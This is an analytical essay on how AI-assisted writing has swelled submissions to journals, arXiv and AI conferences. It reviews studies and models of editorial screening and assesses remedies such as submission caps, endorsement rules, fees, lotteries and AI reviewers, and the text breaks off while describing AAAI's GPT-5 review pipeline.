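Elsevier received about 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. Submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) compares these figures with an estimate that the number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. However, a paper that three journals reject counts as three submissions, so some of the growth may come from resubmitted manuscripts as journals reject more of them.

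Silverchair, the company behind the submission system ScholarOne, has published eight years of data on how reviewers respond to invitations. NISO, a standards body for publishers and libraries, summarizes the data in *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). According to that summary, invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22% in 2024. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each acceptance. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate would produce about as many reviews as in 2018. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so each reviewer is apparently doing about a third fewer reviews.

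Silverchair is wary of calling this a crisis, a word it thinks benefits publishers, vendors and funders in different ways. The decline also began before ChatGPT. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations leading to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Some journals now reject papers because they have too few reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter that Turner and his co-authors received about their survey of software practices in bioinformatics. The editors gave no opinion of the paper, but wrote that submissions had risen dramatically and that they could not consider the paper with their current reviewing capacity. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months and was turning down more review requests than ever.

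A journal that rejects papers regardless of content is in effect running a lottery, but a shortage of reviewers can also put strange papers at a particular disadvantage. *SE Journals in 2036* (Menzies, Avgeriou and colleagues, 2026), written by editors of six software engineering journals, reports that one of these journals, JSS, decided in 2025 to send at most 20 review invitations per submission. When an editor reached the limit, JSS assumed the paper was outside its scope and desk-rejected it.

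Suppose a paper needs two reviewers and each specialist has a 22% chance of agreeing to review it, independently of the others. The cap then stops about 5% of papers. If specialists agree half as often to review an odd paper, because few of them feel competent to judge it, the cap stops 34% of odd papers before anyone has judged them. But specialists may not behave this way. Achim cites a survey in which a paper's expected contribution to its field was among the main reasons people gave for agreeing to review, so a striking claim could attract reviewers.

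### One journal's submissions since 2021

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the change inside a journal. As the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*, they could examine all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, including those the journal didn't publish. They scored each abstract for AI-written text using Pangram, a commercial detector. A check on 230 full manuscripts suggested that the abstract's score was a fair guide to the rest of the manuscript on average, but not for individual papers.

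Submissions were 42% higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the increase since before its release may be larger. Submissions with little or no AI text fell, so AI-assisted ones account for more than the whole increase. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among papers with a decision after review |
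|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15.3% |

The last column follows from Gartenberg and colleagues' counts. It matters because about a third of the reviewed papers in the top band had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because they were recent.

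Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors mostly didn't recognise the text as AI-written and judged the papers to be weak. The last column gives some support to that view. If editors had been unfairly harsh on AI-assisted papers, the ones they sent to review should have been unusually good, and reviewers should have liked them better than other papers, but they liked them less. The same test suggested bias among editors at *Science*, whose favoured authors did worse in review. The test can't rule out that editors and reviewers share a dislike of AI-assisted papers.

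When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the decision. A high AI score may therefore reflect who submits such papers more than what AI does to a given paper, although this comparison has less data. A journal that rejected papers for a high score would largely be selecting by author, and would have lost the 15 papers in the top band that editors invited their authors to revise. Author location was even more strongly associated with the outcome. Teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language were 32 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected, after allowing for AI use and readability. Topic, method and framing could all contribute to that gap, and the study can't separate them.

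*Organization Science* responded to the increase in submissions by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to about 60, all volunteers. This kept the load on each editor from rising, though some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Because the journal has handled the increase mostly with more editors' time, it has not had to screen manuscripts as much more strictly as the volume alone would imply.

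The task force also searched other journals for the rejected papers, but found too few to draw conclusions about false rejections. It traced 0.8% of those with the lowest AI scores (about 33 papers) and 1.9% of those with the highest (about eight). None of the eight was in a selective journal. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that many of the missing papers are still under review elsewhere. But some of the rejections date from 2021, and most papers rejected by the medical journals were eventually published elsewhere, so the search probably missed most of the papers that have since been published.

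### What a manuscript used to reveal

Editors never had time to check whether each submission was correct. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) explains that they relied instead on the effort needed to produce a plausible paper. It used to take expertise, data and months of work, which kept out many people who weren't serious. Ma also distinguishes between a paper's novelty, significance and validity. Reviewers can often form a first impression of novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and what they know of the field. To judge validity, they have to trace the argument through the evidence, methods and unstated assumptions, and every new reader has to do so again. In a quick screen, reviewers can therefore judge novelty and significance reasonably well but have to take validity largely on trust.

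Good prose was one reason to trust a manuscript. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says that AI now gives articles a "gloss" that makes them sound better when the underlying argument "isn't quite there".

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the author's first abstract that resembled the rewritten ones.

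Authors who adopted AI increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who hadn't. Among the groups the study compared, the increase ranged from 24% on arXiv for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This fits the idea that AI saves the most effort for people writing in a second language.

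Kusumegi and colleagues then measured the complexity of the writing from sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and again when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

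The two patterns partly cancel for an editor who can't tell which papers had AI help, so complex prose becomes much less useful as a cue. It may never have been a general cue. Gartenberg and colleagues used the same readability formula and found that, at *Organization Science*, papers with harder-to-read abstracts did slightly worse even after adjusting for AI use.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Authors chose whether to adopt AI, and a productive spell gives an author more chances to trigger the detector, so AI may not have caused all of the rise in output. The detector misses text that authors have edited heavily. The models were also much weaker than current ones. For triage, publication and reviewers' scores are also limited measures because they result from screening. The reversal shows that reviewers thought less of AI-assisted papers with elaborate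 prose, but not how many of those papers were wrong.

#### Falling back on names

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a manuscript by its writing may turn to the author's pedigree and institution. In an experiment that Kuhle cites, Huber and colleagues sent referees the same paper but varied the author name shown. Of the referees who saw only the name of the Nobel laureate co-author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior co-author's name.

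In Kuhle's model, readers ignore, check or trust a paper according to its author's reputation, which is the probability that the author's papers are correct. If using a correct result is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking takes effort c, readers ignore authors with a reputation below c/V, trust those above 1 − c/D, and check those in between. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.5, they check authors whose reputations lie between 0.5 and 0.75. As papers multiply and attention becomes scarcer, c rises towards two-thirds and the range closes. Readers then trust everyone above two-thirds and ignore everyone else, so they no longer check an author who is right 60% of the time.

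That rule doesn't depend on what a paper claims. It would lose a disproportionate share of correct unprecedented claims only if people without a reputation made a disproportionate share of them, and the model doesn't show whether they do. The rule would also err in the other direction, because a famous author's strange claim would pass unchecked.

### Achim's model of the editor's problem

Achim shows that making papers easier to write can harm peer review even if the number of authors stays the same and the editor allocates reviewers as well as possible. Problems in peer review are usually attributed to overload.

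In the model, researchers know how good their own projects are, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, roughly how ambitious and extensive the work is. Broader papers take more effort to produce and generally take longer to check. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Review turns private claims into verified knowledge, and an extra hour spent on a strong project produces more of it than an extra hour spent on a weak one. Authors want verification but weigh it against the effort of writing. Reviewers offer their hours before they know which papers they will get, and they offer more when an average hour of review produces more verified knowledge.

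With two grades of author, weak and strong, the editor would like to direct the more productive reviewing to strong work. Scope can identify that work only if weak authors prefer not to write broad papers. A weak author has no reason to imitate a strong one as long as

v(broad) − v(narrow) ≤ c(broad) − c(narrow)

Here v is the verified value that the weak author would get from the review attached to each type of paper, and c is the effort that author would need to write the paper. Suppose the review of a broad paper is worth 3 units more to the weak author, but the broad paper takes 4 units more effort to write, so imitation isn't worthwhile. If AI halves the effort of writing, the extra effort falls to 2 units and imitation becomes worthwhile.

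The editor can respond by demanding more scope. If costs are proportional to scope, doubling the difference in scope brings the extra cost back to 4, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that preserving any fixed advantage for the broad paper eventually exhausts any finite supply of reviewer time. The editor can instead make the two reviews more alike, until the gain from imitation falls below 2. Strong papers then get less scrutiny than would be most productive, and weak papers get more.

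#### Why a better rule doesn't help

Achim shows that, past some point, making papers easier to write can't increase the knowledge that a fixed number of reviewer hours verifies, and may reduce it, even if the editor always uses the best possible rule. Once writing is very easy, the only remaining constraint on the editor's rule is the temptation for weak authors to write broader papers. That temptation was weaker slightly earlier, when broad papers were harder to write. The editor could therefore have used the later date's best rule at the earlier date, with the same reviewer hours and the same result, so the best rule at the earlier date must have been at least as good.

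Reviewers offer fewer hours because each hour achieves less. If the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours they give, verified knowledge in equilibrium is also proportional to the square of those hours. A 10% fall in hours then corresponds to a 19% fall in verified knowledge.

In some versions of the model, the decline stops when the editor begins treating all authors alike, after which making papers easier to write has no further effect. In other versions, strong work remains better suited to broad papers with lighter review, so treating authors with stronger and weaker work differently still saves reviewer time. Weaker authors then always have a reason to imitate stronger ones, and both reviewing hours and verified knowledge keep falling as writing gets easier.

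If the editor could see quality, imitation would be impossible. Reducing the effort of writing would only make it easier for authors to take part, and verified knowledge and reviewer hours would rise or stay level. In Achim's two-type example, an editor who sees quality gives weak authors no review. An editor who can't see it gives everyone some review once writing takes little enough effort. Desk rejection therefore makes sense in this model only if a quick look reveals something about quality that the paper's scope doesn't.

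#### The assumptions behind the result

The loss arises mostly because editors cannot see a manuscript's quality, though real editors know more than Achim's. They know the field and can see who wrote the paper. This knowledge reduces the loss to the extent that it is accurate, but it also lets prestige and unfamiliarity influence the decision.

The model also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but no faster to check. Achim shows that better checking tools increase both verified knowledge and reviewer hours, so mathematics with formal proofs may already be an exception. The model further assumes that checking time grows without limit as a paper's scope widens. Otherwise, the editor could demand more scope without adding to reviewers' work.

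Authors in Achim's model care only about the knowledge that review establishes, but real authors often need publications. Gartenberg and colleagues identified the business schools whose publishing had shifted most towards a list of prestigious journals after a ranking based on that list appeared in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more from these schools than from comparable ones. Authors who want a publication whether or not it verifies anything would find imitation more tempting than Achim assumes. The large number of extra papers, which he leaves out, would be a further problem.

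Achim doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether journals have reached it. The falling acceptance rate for review invitations is consistent with his account, but the decline began long before AI and is equally consistent with simple overload. Kusumegi's reversal is closer to his mechanism, since it concerns what an editor can infer from a paper's appearance.

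Authors in the model also differ only in quality, so it has no penalty for unfamiliarity, but it does suggest one way such a penalty could grow. An unknown author with an odd result has long been able to show that it deserves attention by doing extra work, such as adding a second dataset or answering every obvious objection in an appendix. A familiar claim needs this less because readers already find it plausible. If a machine can produce the same appendix for any claim in a few minutes, the appendix becomes less informative, which hurts the unknown author more than the conventional one.

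### What each remedy would turn away

Submission fees replace the writing effort that AI has removed. Achim finds that a fee which rises with a paper's scope can deter imitation however little effort writing takes. In his two-type example, such a fee restores the result that an editor who sees quality would achieve. A flat fee can't do this because it is the same for broad and narrow papers, so it affects only who submits.

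Real fees are mostly flat. In a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6% charged a submission fee, with a median of $143. The census doesn't show whether fees improved the mix of papers. In the worked illustration, with a pass mark of 2, an author who pays $143 per attempt would spend an average of about $460 to get a correct familiar claim to an expert, $2,100 for a correct unprecedented one and $6,200 for a wrong familiar one. Flat fees would therefore discourage wrong claims most, but they would also discourage correct unprecedented claims more than correct familiar ones.

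This assumes that authors know their chances and can afford the fee. A company could submit 10,000 machine-written papers for $1.43 million, while a student with one strange result might hesitate over $143. Achim also considers a market in which authors pay for the reviewer time they use. Since they bear its full cost, hidden quality no longer distorts how that time is allocated. But he notes that paying reviewers by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care, and such a market would exclude correct claims whose authors can't pay.

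#### Two tiers of review

Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes a proposal by public-health researchers Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson to sort papers by type of study. AI would review simpler work, such as systematic reviews and cross-sectional surveys, which look at a population at one moment. People would review experiments, long-term studies, qualitative research, meta-analyses and work on methods. A journal could label the AI-reviewed papers or publish them in a companion journal. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme.

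Study type is a fairly good basis for sorting because an author can't turn a survey into an experiment by polishing it. But a simple survey may be the first study to show an unexpected pattern, and under this scheme no expert would normally examine it. Patterson accepts that the AI-reviewed tier would be second-class "in some ways", since part of the aim is to reward more demanding work. Readers might therefore discount a surprising survey result because it was published in that tier.

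How much the tier would lose depends on how often AI reviewers accept papers that contradict their own answers, and Kuhle's model gives a rough limit. Suppose each careful human-written paper on a question has an 80% chance of being right, and the AI reviewer accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer. When the AI is wrong, 80% of the papers contradict it. If it accepts fewer than one in four of those, most of the papers it accepts will repeat its error, even though people wrote all of them. A systematic review based on these papers would report the error as the consensus.

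Maddock and Patterson propose that people recheck a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers and track corrections after publication. These checks would miss correct claims that the AI rejected unless the sample also included rejected papers.

#### Checks before human review

Many journals already check papers in stages. At *Organization Science*, a managing editor looks for plagiarism and other obvious problems, a deputy editor decides whether the paper should go further, and a senior editor closer to the subject decides whether to find reviewers. Menzies and colleagues report that the software engineering journal TOSEM introduced three levels of editorial screening in 2025, when it received around 2,000 submissions and revisions and handled them in 67 days on average. Putting generalists first saves specialists' time, but it also means that an unprecedented claim must get past an editor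 who knows less about the subject before it reaches one who might see why it could be right.

Menzies and colleagues would automate the early stages of review. Writing as if from 2036, they imagine software that rejects papers lacking a discussion of related work, a statement of limitations, or links to code and data. Other software would summarise each paper's contribution and flag anything that doesn't match the journal's expectations, and experts would read the remaining papers. Submissions would also have to "compile", meaning their analysis code runs in a standard environment.

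A language model can write a related-work section in seconds, so the structural checks would catch careless human work more often than machine-generated work. Running the code is a better test, because fluent prose can't make a broken analysis work. The flags are riskier for unprecedented claims, which are likely to differ from what a journal expects. Menzies and colleagues sensibly don't let a flag reject a paper and leave experts to decide on borderline or novel work, but a busy expert might still treat the flag as final.

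Ma proposes a different kind of preparation, in which authors add a diagram to the paper linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reader could then check one link at a time without reconstructing the argument from the prose. Ma has built only a prototype, and making a good diagram takes expert judgment. If the method worked, it could help unprecedented claims more than familiar ones, because a sceptical reader could go straight to the step that seemed wrong.

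Menzies and colleagues also want journals to share reviews, so that a rejected paper's reports go with it to the next journal. This would save much duplicated work and stop authors from resubmitting unchanged papers until they get lucky. But a correct claim without precedent also depends on luck to get published, and resubmission would help it much less if the second journal deferred to the first journal's reports.

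#### Partial lotteries

Menzies and colleagues suggest a lottery for papers that editors can't confidently sort with a quick screen. Editors would score every submission, send those above a threshold to reviewers, and randomly pick some of the rest for review, with better odds for higher scores. They could adjust the threshold to match the number of reviewers available. Menzies and colleagues imagine conferences using such lotteries by 2030 but offer no results from a real one.

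A lottery doesn't always help unprecedented claims. In the worked illustration, a pass mark of 2 sends 501 claims to experts, including 3.3 correct unprecedented claims and 293 correct familiar ones. If half of those places instead go to the highest-scoring claims and the other half to claims drawn at random from the rest, these numbers fall to 2.7 and about 195. Both fall because even the correct unprecedented claims, despite their penalty, had a slightly better chance of passing the screen than of being drawn at random. If the penalty is 2 instead of 1, the same change raises the number of correct unprecedented claims that experts see from 0.3 to 1.4, but the number of correct familiar ones still falls by about a third.

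A journal can't know in advance which of these situations it is in, but the lottery would help it find out. Reviewers fully examine the papers drawn from below the threshold, so the journal can use them to check what it would otherwise have rejected. In the illustration, the 250 or so papers chosen at random would include only one or two correct unprecedented claims, so a journal would have to combine several years of draws to learn much about such claims. If the odds of being drawn depended on the score, it would also have to weight the results to account for those odds.

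Lotteries are vulnerable when machines can write the entries, because someone who submits 1,000 papers gets 1,000 tickets, and each one reduces everyone else's chances. A journal would need to limit entries per author, as the US National Institutes of Health does by capping each lead researcher at six grant applications a year. But Patterson points out that while a funder can count its own applications, nobody can track what an author sends to thousands of separate journals.

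## arXiv's limits on who may submit, what and how often

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science have posted preprints since 1991, has limited each person to two submissions a month. It can do this because, unlike thousands of separate journals, a single website can count what each person submits. The cap is arXiv's fourth new restriction in under a year, and none of the four depends on whether a paper's claims are true.

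### What the moderators check

arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). They hold the highest degree in their field and look at each submission before arXiv posts it. They decide whether the paper is in the right category, meets the basic standards of scholarly writing, and would interest researchers in the field. They can reject course projects, research proposals and plagiarised work, as well as papers they think lack originality or significance. They don't referee papers by working through proofs or checking experiments, and they give authors no comments.

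A paper that gets past a moderator goes straight onto the site, and no expert examines it in depth unless a reader decides to.

According to arXiv's announcement of the cap, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), monthly submissions grew from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

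If 300 moderators split that month's papers equally, each would handle about 135, or four or five every day. The actual workload is less even. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled.

### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

The first rule came at the end of October 2025 and applies only to computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described most of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". The technology news site 404 Media reports that arXiv presented the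 change as stricter enforcement of an old policy. arXiv had never routinely accepted such papers, but moderators had let some in when the topic was of academic interest and they knew the author's work.

This screen sorts papers by type. Most surveys contain few new claims, so the loss is probably small. The loss is larger when someone argues that a whole field has misread its own evidence, because that argument needs no new experiment and is naturally written as a position paper or critical survey. Its author now has to persuade reviewers from the field before arXiv will post it. Any unfamiliarity penalty those reviewers apply now affects the preprint too, even though authors used preprints partly to avoid waiting for reviewers.

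arXiv's limits on surveys do not affect wrong results in ordinary research papers. An author can also turn a weak survey into a research paper by adding a small experiment, which an AI agent could run overnight.

### Endorsement for newcomers

Until January 2026, a first-time submitter with an email address from a reputable university or research institution could post without further checks. Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He hoped the rule would discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

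Endorsing takes much less work than reviewing. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, but not to read it closely or verify it. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has no connection with current research in the area. The second ground comes close to an explicit unfamiliarity penalty. It is a sensible way to stop the theories of everything that physicists have long received in the mail, but it could also exclude a correct result that has no connection with current research.

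A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor for an endorsement, so the rule is a small burden for most students. It is harder on a researcher whose colleagues don't use arXiv. An established scientist moving into a new field also needs an endorser, because an endorsement covers only one subject area. Someone who brings a method from biology into mathematics may not know anyone in mathematics to ask.

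An author needs only one endorsement. If each person approached has a 20% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, an author who asks five people has a 67% chance of getting one. If the work is strange and each person has only a 5% chance of agreeing, that falls to 23%. arXiv discourages mass emails to potential endorsers, and people in one field often refuse for the same reasons, so their decisions may not be independent.

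Whether the endorsement rule stops correct unprecedented claims more often than wrong ones depends on how many of each come from newcomers and how many of those newcomers find an endorser. As an invented example, suppose newcomers write 10% of correct familiar claims, 40% of correct unprecedented ones and 50% of wrong ones, and half of all newcomers find an endorser. The rule then stops 5%, 20% and 25% of these claims respectively, so it stops wrong claims most often. But if only a quarter of newcomers with correct unprecedented claims find an endorser, the rule stops 30% of those claims and still 25% of wrong ones. The ordering is therefore sensitive to the shares assumed.

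People without an endorsement can still send the paper to a journal or put it on their own website. In computer science these are poor substitutes, because a paper on arXiv can itself confer status, as Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, observes (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Anyone who has already posted in a subject area can keep posting papers there without an endorser, including wrong ones written by a machine.

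### A year's suspension for unchecked AI text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. arXiv will ban them for a year, and afterwards they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. arXiv needs "incontrovertible evidence" to impose the penalty. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in a table with "the real numbers from your experiments".

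A moderator has to document the problem and a section chair has to confirm it, according to remarks by Dietterich reproduced by the website techyes. Authors can appeal. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder second stage to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv will ask for prior peer review in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and will typically drop the requirement after three papers.

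Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check the model's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. This is reasonable as a judgment of probability. Suppose half of all papers are correct, and invented references appear in 1% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then only one in six papers with an invented reference would be correct. But arXiv would still be rejecting those correct papers, and the suspension also blocks everything else the author writes that year. A researcher with a correct and unprecedented result could be suspended because a model invented a reference while tidying the bibliography. Researchers writing in a second language may be at greater risk, since they seem to gain the most from AI help.

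The rule stops few wrong claims from careful authors, who can use software to check that their references exist and can delete any leftover notes. 闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, recalls that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used the AI writing tool Prism to turn an experiment he had never run into a paper in 54 seconds. If a paper like that cites only real work, it may contain no incontrovertible evidence. Sigurðsson says arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but testing and installing them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

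#### Enforcement and deterrence

Richardson commends the aim but doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. He cites an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. For example, if 5,000 such papers appeared in a year and staff could settle ten cases a week, they would handle about one in ten. If staff pursued only a few cases, authors would have little reason to change.

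Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, supports the ban because she thinks it mainly targets paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale. She also thinks science has many rules but few ways to enforce them.

Sigurðsson has replied to critics that they don't see what arXiv rejects, some of which is "really really egregious". The blog Economist Writing Every Day quotes him as saying that the extra penalty is largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. This is a good argument for a penalty beyond rejection, since resubmitting by machine takes almost no effort and a year's ban makes the first attempt risky.

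His reply also suggests that these rules are all hard to judge from outside, because only arXiv's staff and moderators see the rejected papers. He told CERN Courier that the rejection rate had risen and that the number of papers held for closer review had risen faster, with many of those eventually rejected. He gave no figures, and finding out how many of the rejected papers were correct would require an audit, for which arXiv has few expert hours to spare.

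### Two submissions a month

Boboris says the cap replaces a natural limit. Before AI, one person could write only so many papers, and moderators restrained the few who submitted far more. Nobody now knows what a reasonable number is. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out new norms for authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

Dietterich also cites fairness. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's good papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin" papers with a narrow scope and "salami" papers made by splitting one study into several articles. It still allows authors to use AI as a research tool if they disclose it.

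The details of the cap matter for what it stops. 闻 gives the main ones:

- The two submissions cover the whole site, so an author can't get two more by choosing another category.
- A rejected paper uses up a submission, because it has already taken a moderator's time.
- A paper that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count.
- There is no exception for conference deadlines, and an older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies.

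A paper counts only toward the limit of the person who uploads it, and arXiv tells co-authors to agree among themselves who that will be. Ten co-authors can therefore post 20 joint papers a month, while someone who works alone can post two. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do this just as easily. The endorsement rule makes it slightly harder, since a mill has to find endorsers for any new accounts, but it doesn't affect accounts that already have a record. One person with a very large batch can't avoid the cap, and would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on GitHub in October 2026.

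#### The third paper of the month

Most authors with a third good paper in a month have to wait until the first of the next month, a short delay compared with the year or more that rejected ecologists waited on average. The delay grows for authors who regularly exceed the limit. Someone who finishes three papers a month will have a backlog of 12 after a year, which would take six months to clear even if they wrote nothing more. Authors can avoid the wait by including the third result in another paper, which arXiv would presumably prefer to a thin paper split off from the same work.

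Because rejected papers count toward the cap, it could also put strange papers at a disadvantage even if no moderator dislikes them. Suppose an author has three papers ready, two conventional and one that contradicts what the field believes. Moderators are more likely to decline the strange one, and a rejection would use up half the author's allowance for the month. arXiv also warns authors to expect closer scrutiny after a rejection. It is safer to submit the conventional papers first, and an author who always has two of those ready may never submit the other. Avasthi makes a similar point about self-censorship. But an author who writes only a few papers a year nearly always has a submission to spare, so the cap gives them no reason to hold a strange paper back.

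The cap applies whether or not a paper is correct, so an author whose papers are all wrong can still submit 24 a year.

#### Who bears the cost

Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv blames a small share of authors but restricts everyone. She argues that the people who notice the limit will include a lab with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone facing a conference deadline. She also objects to arXiv's request for papers that are "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". In her view, preprint servers exist so that authors can decide for themselves when work is ready to share, even if it is too early or too strange for any journal.

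arXiv had already been restricting individual authors who caused trouble, at its moderators' discretion, but each decision takes a moderator's time and the number of such authors has grown. A uniform cap requires no judgment about individual authors, which also makes it crude. A submission fee would let a prolific author pay for a third paper instead of waiting, but it would shut out people who can't pay.

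Avasthi would rather have machines do more of the moderation. Authors would attach the raw data, code and version history behind a paper, along with a record of what any AI tools did. Papers with this trail would go through quickly, while the rest would wait for a closer look. The clear advantage over arXiv's four rules is that this test depends on the work itself, so a newcomer with a strange result could meet it as easily as a famous professor. It would suit experiments and computations best. A theoretical paper has little to attach beyond its argument, unless it is mathematics and the author can supply a formal proof. Even a real trail doesn't guarantee that the paper's conclusion is right, just as code that a reader can rerun doesn't. arXiv seems to disagree with Avasthi only about what to do until it has better tools, not about the need for them.

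Cutts is more sympathetic to the cap. She compares it to a penpal app that deliberately delays every message, which made her think harder about what she wrote. She also suggests that publishing fewer papers needn't slow progress. Her comparison works less well for an author who has already finished a third paper than for one who is still choosing which papers to write.

Authors who reach the limit also have fewer other places to submit. Cutts notes that several journals and conferences have introduced similar caps, and that the Center for Open Science suspended submissions to its OSF Preprints server in August 2025.

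### The first month under the cap

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. Growth had averaged about 3% a month over the previous two years, so it does not appear to have slowed, although one month is very little evidence.

The cap can remove only what people submit beyond their first two papers each month. If 300 people had each submitted ten papers in September, limiting them to two would have removed 2,400 submissions, or 6% of the total, and ordinary growth would have made up for that in about two months. If arXiv applied the cap to everyone in October, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month. Most submissions must therefore now come from many people who submit one or two papers each, though some of them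 may have been uploading for prolific colleagues.

The October total counts papers, but arXiv was trying to save moderators' time. If the cap mainly limited the few authors whose papers took the most time to moderate, moderators could have had less work that month even with a record number of submissions.

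## AI reviewers as first readers at AAAI-26 and after

arXiv can post a paper that nobody has read closely, but a conference owes every submission several reviews and has to reject most papers by a fixed date. In 2025 AAAI, one of the largest artificial intelligence conferences, tried to ease the load by giving every paper an AI reviewer as well as human ones.

The table shows how quickly three similar conferences have grown. The counts come from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), except the 2026 NeurIPS count, which comes from Arbuzov and colleagues.

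| Conference | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 3,014 | 7,304 | 11,672 | 19,809 |
| ICML | 5,513 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,371 |
| NeurIPS | 9,122 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 |
| Total | 17,649 | 32,628 | 45,354 | 74,889 |

AAAI-26 drew more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The programme chairs later admitted that they were worried when the count passed 30,000. The organisers had to recruit well beyond the usual reviewers to assemble a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous year's.

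ICLR is also limiting submissions. For its 2027 meeting, nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, and an author may submit only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. According to ICLR, about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among the authors, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers by committee members. On those figures, they would still make up roughly one in ten accepted papers. About 40% of the submissions without a qualified reviewer came from authors who had submitted several such papers, so the new limit affects roughly 8% of all submissions. Like arXiv's cap, it applies regardless of what a paper claims.

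### One AI review for every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI's system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write one clearly labelled review of each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review.

Software first turned each PDF into structured text, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

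- Story: what problem the paper addresses, and whether the evidence supports its main argument.
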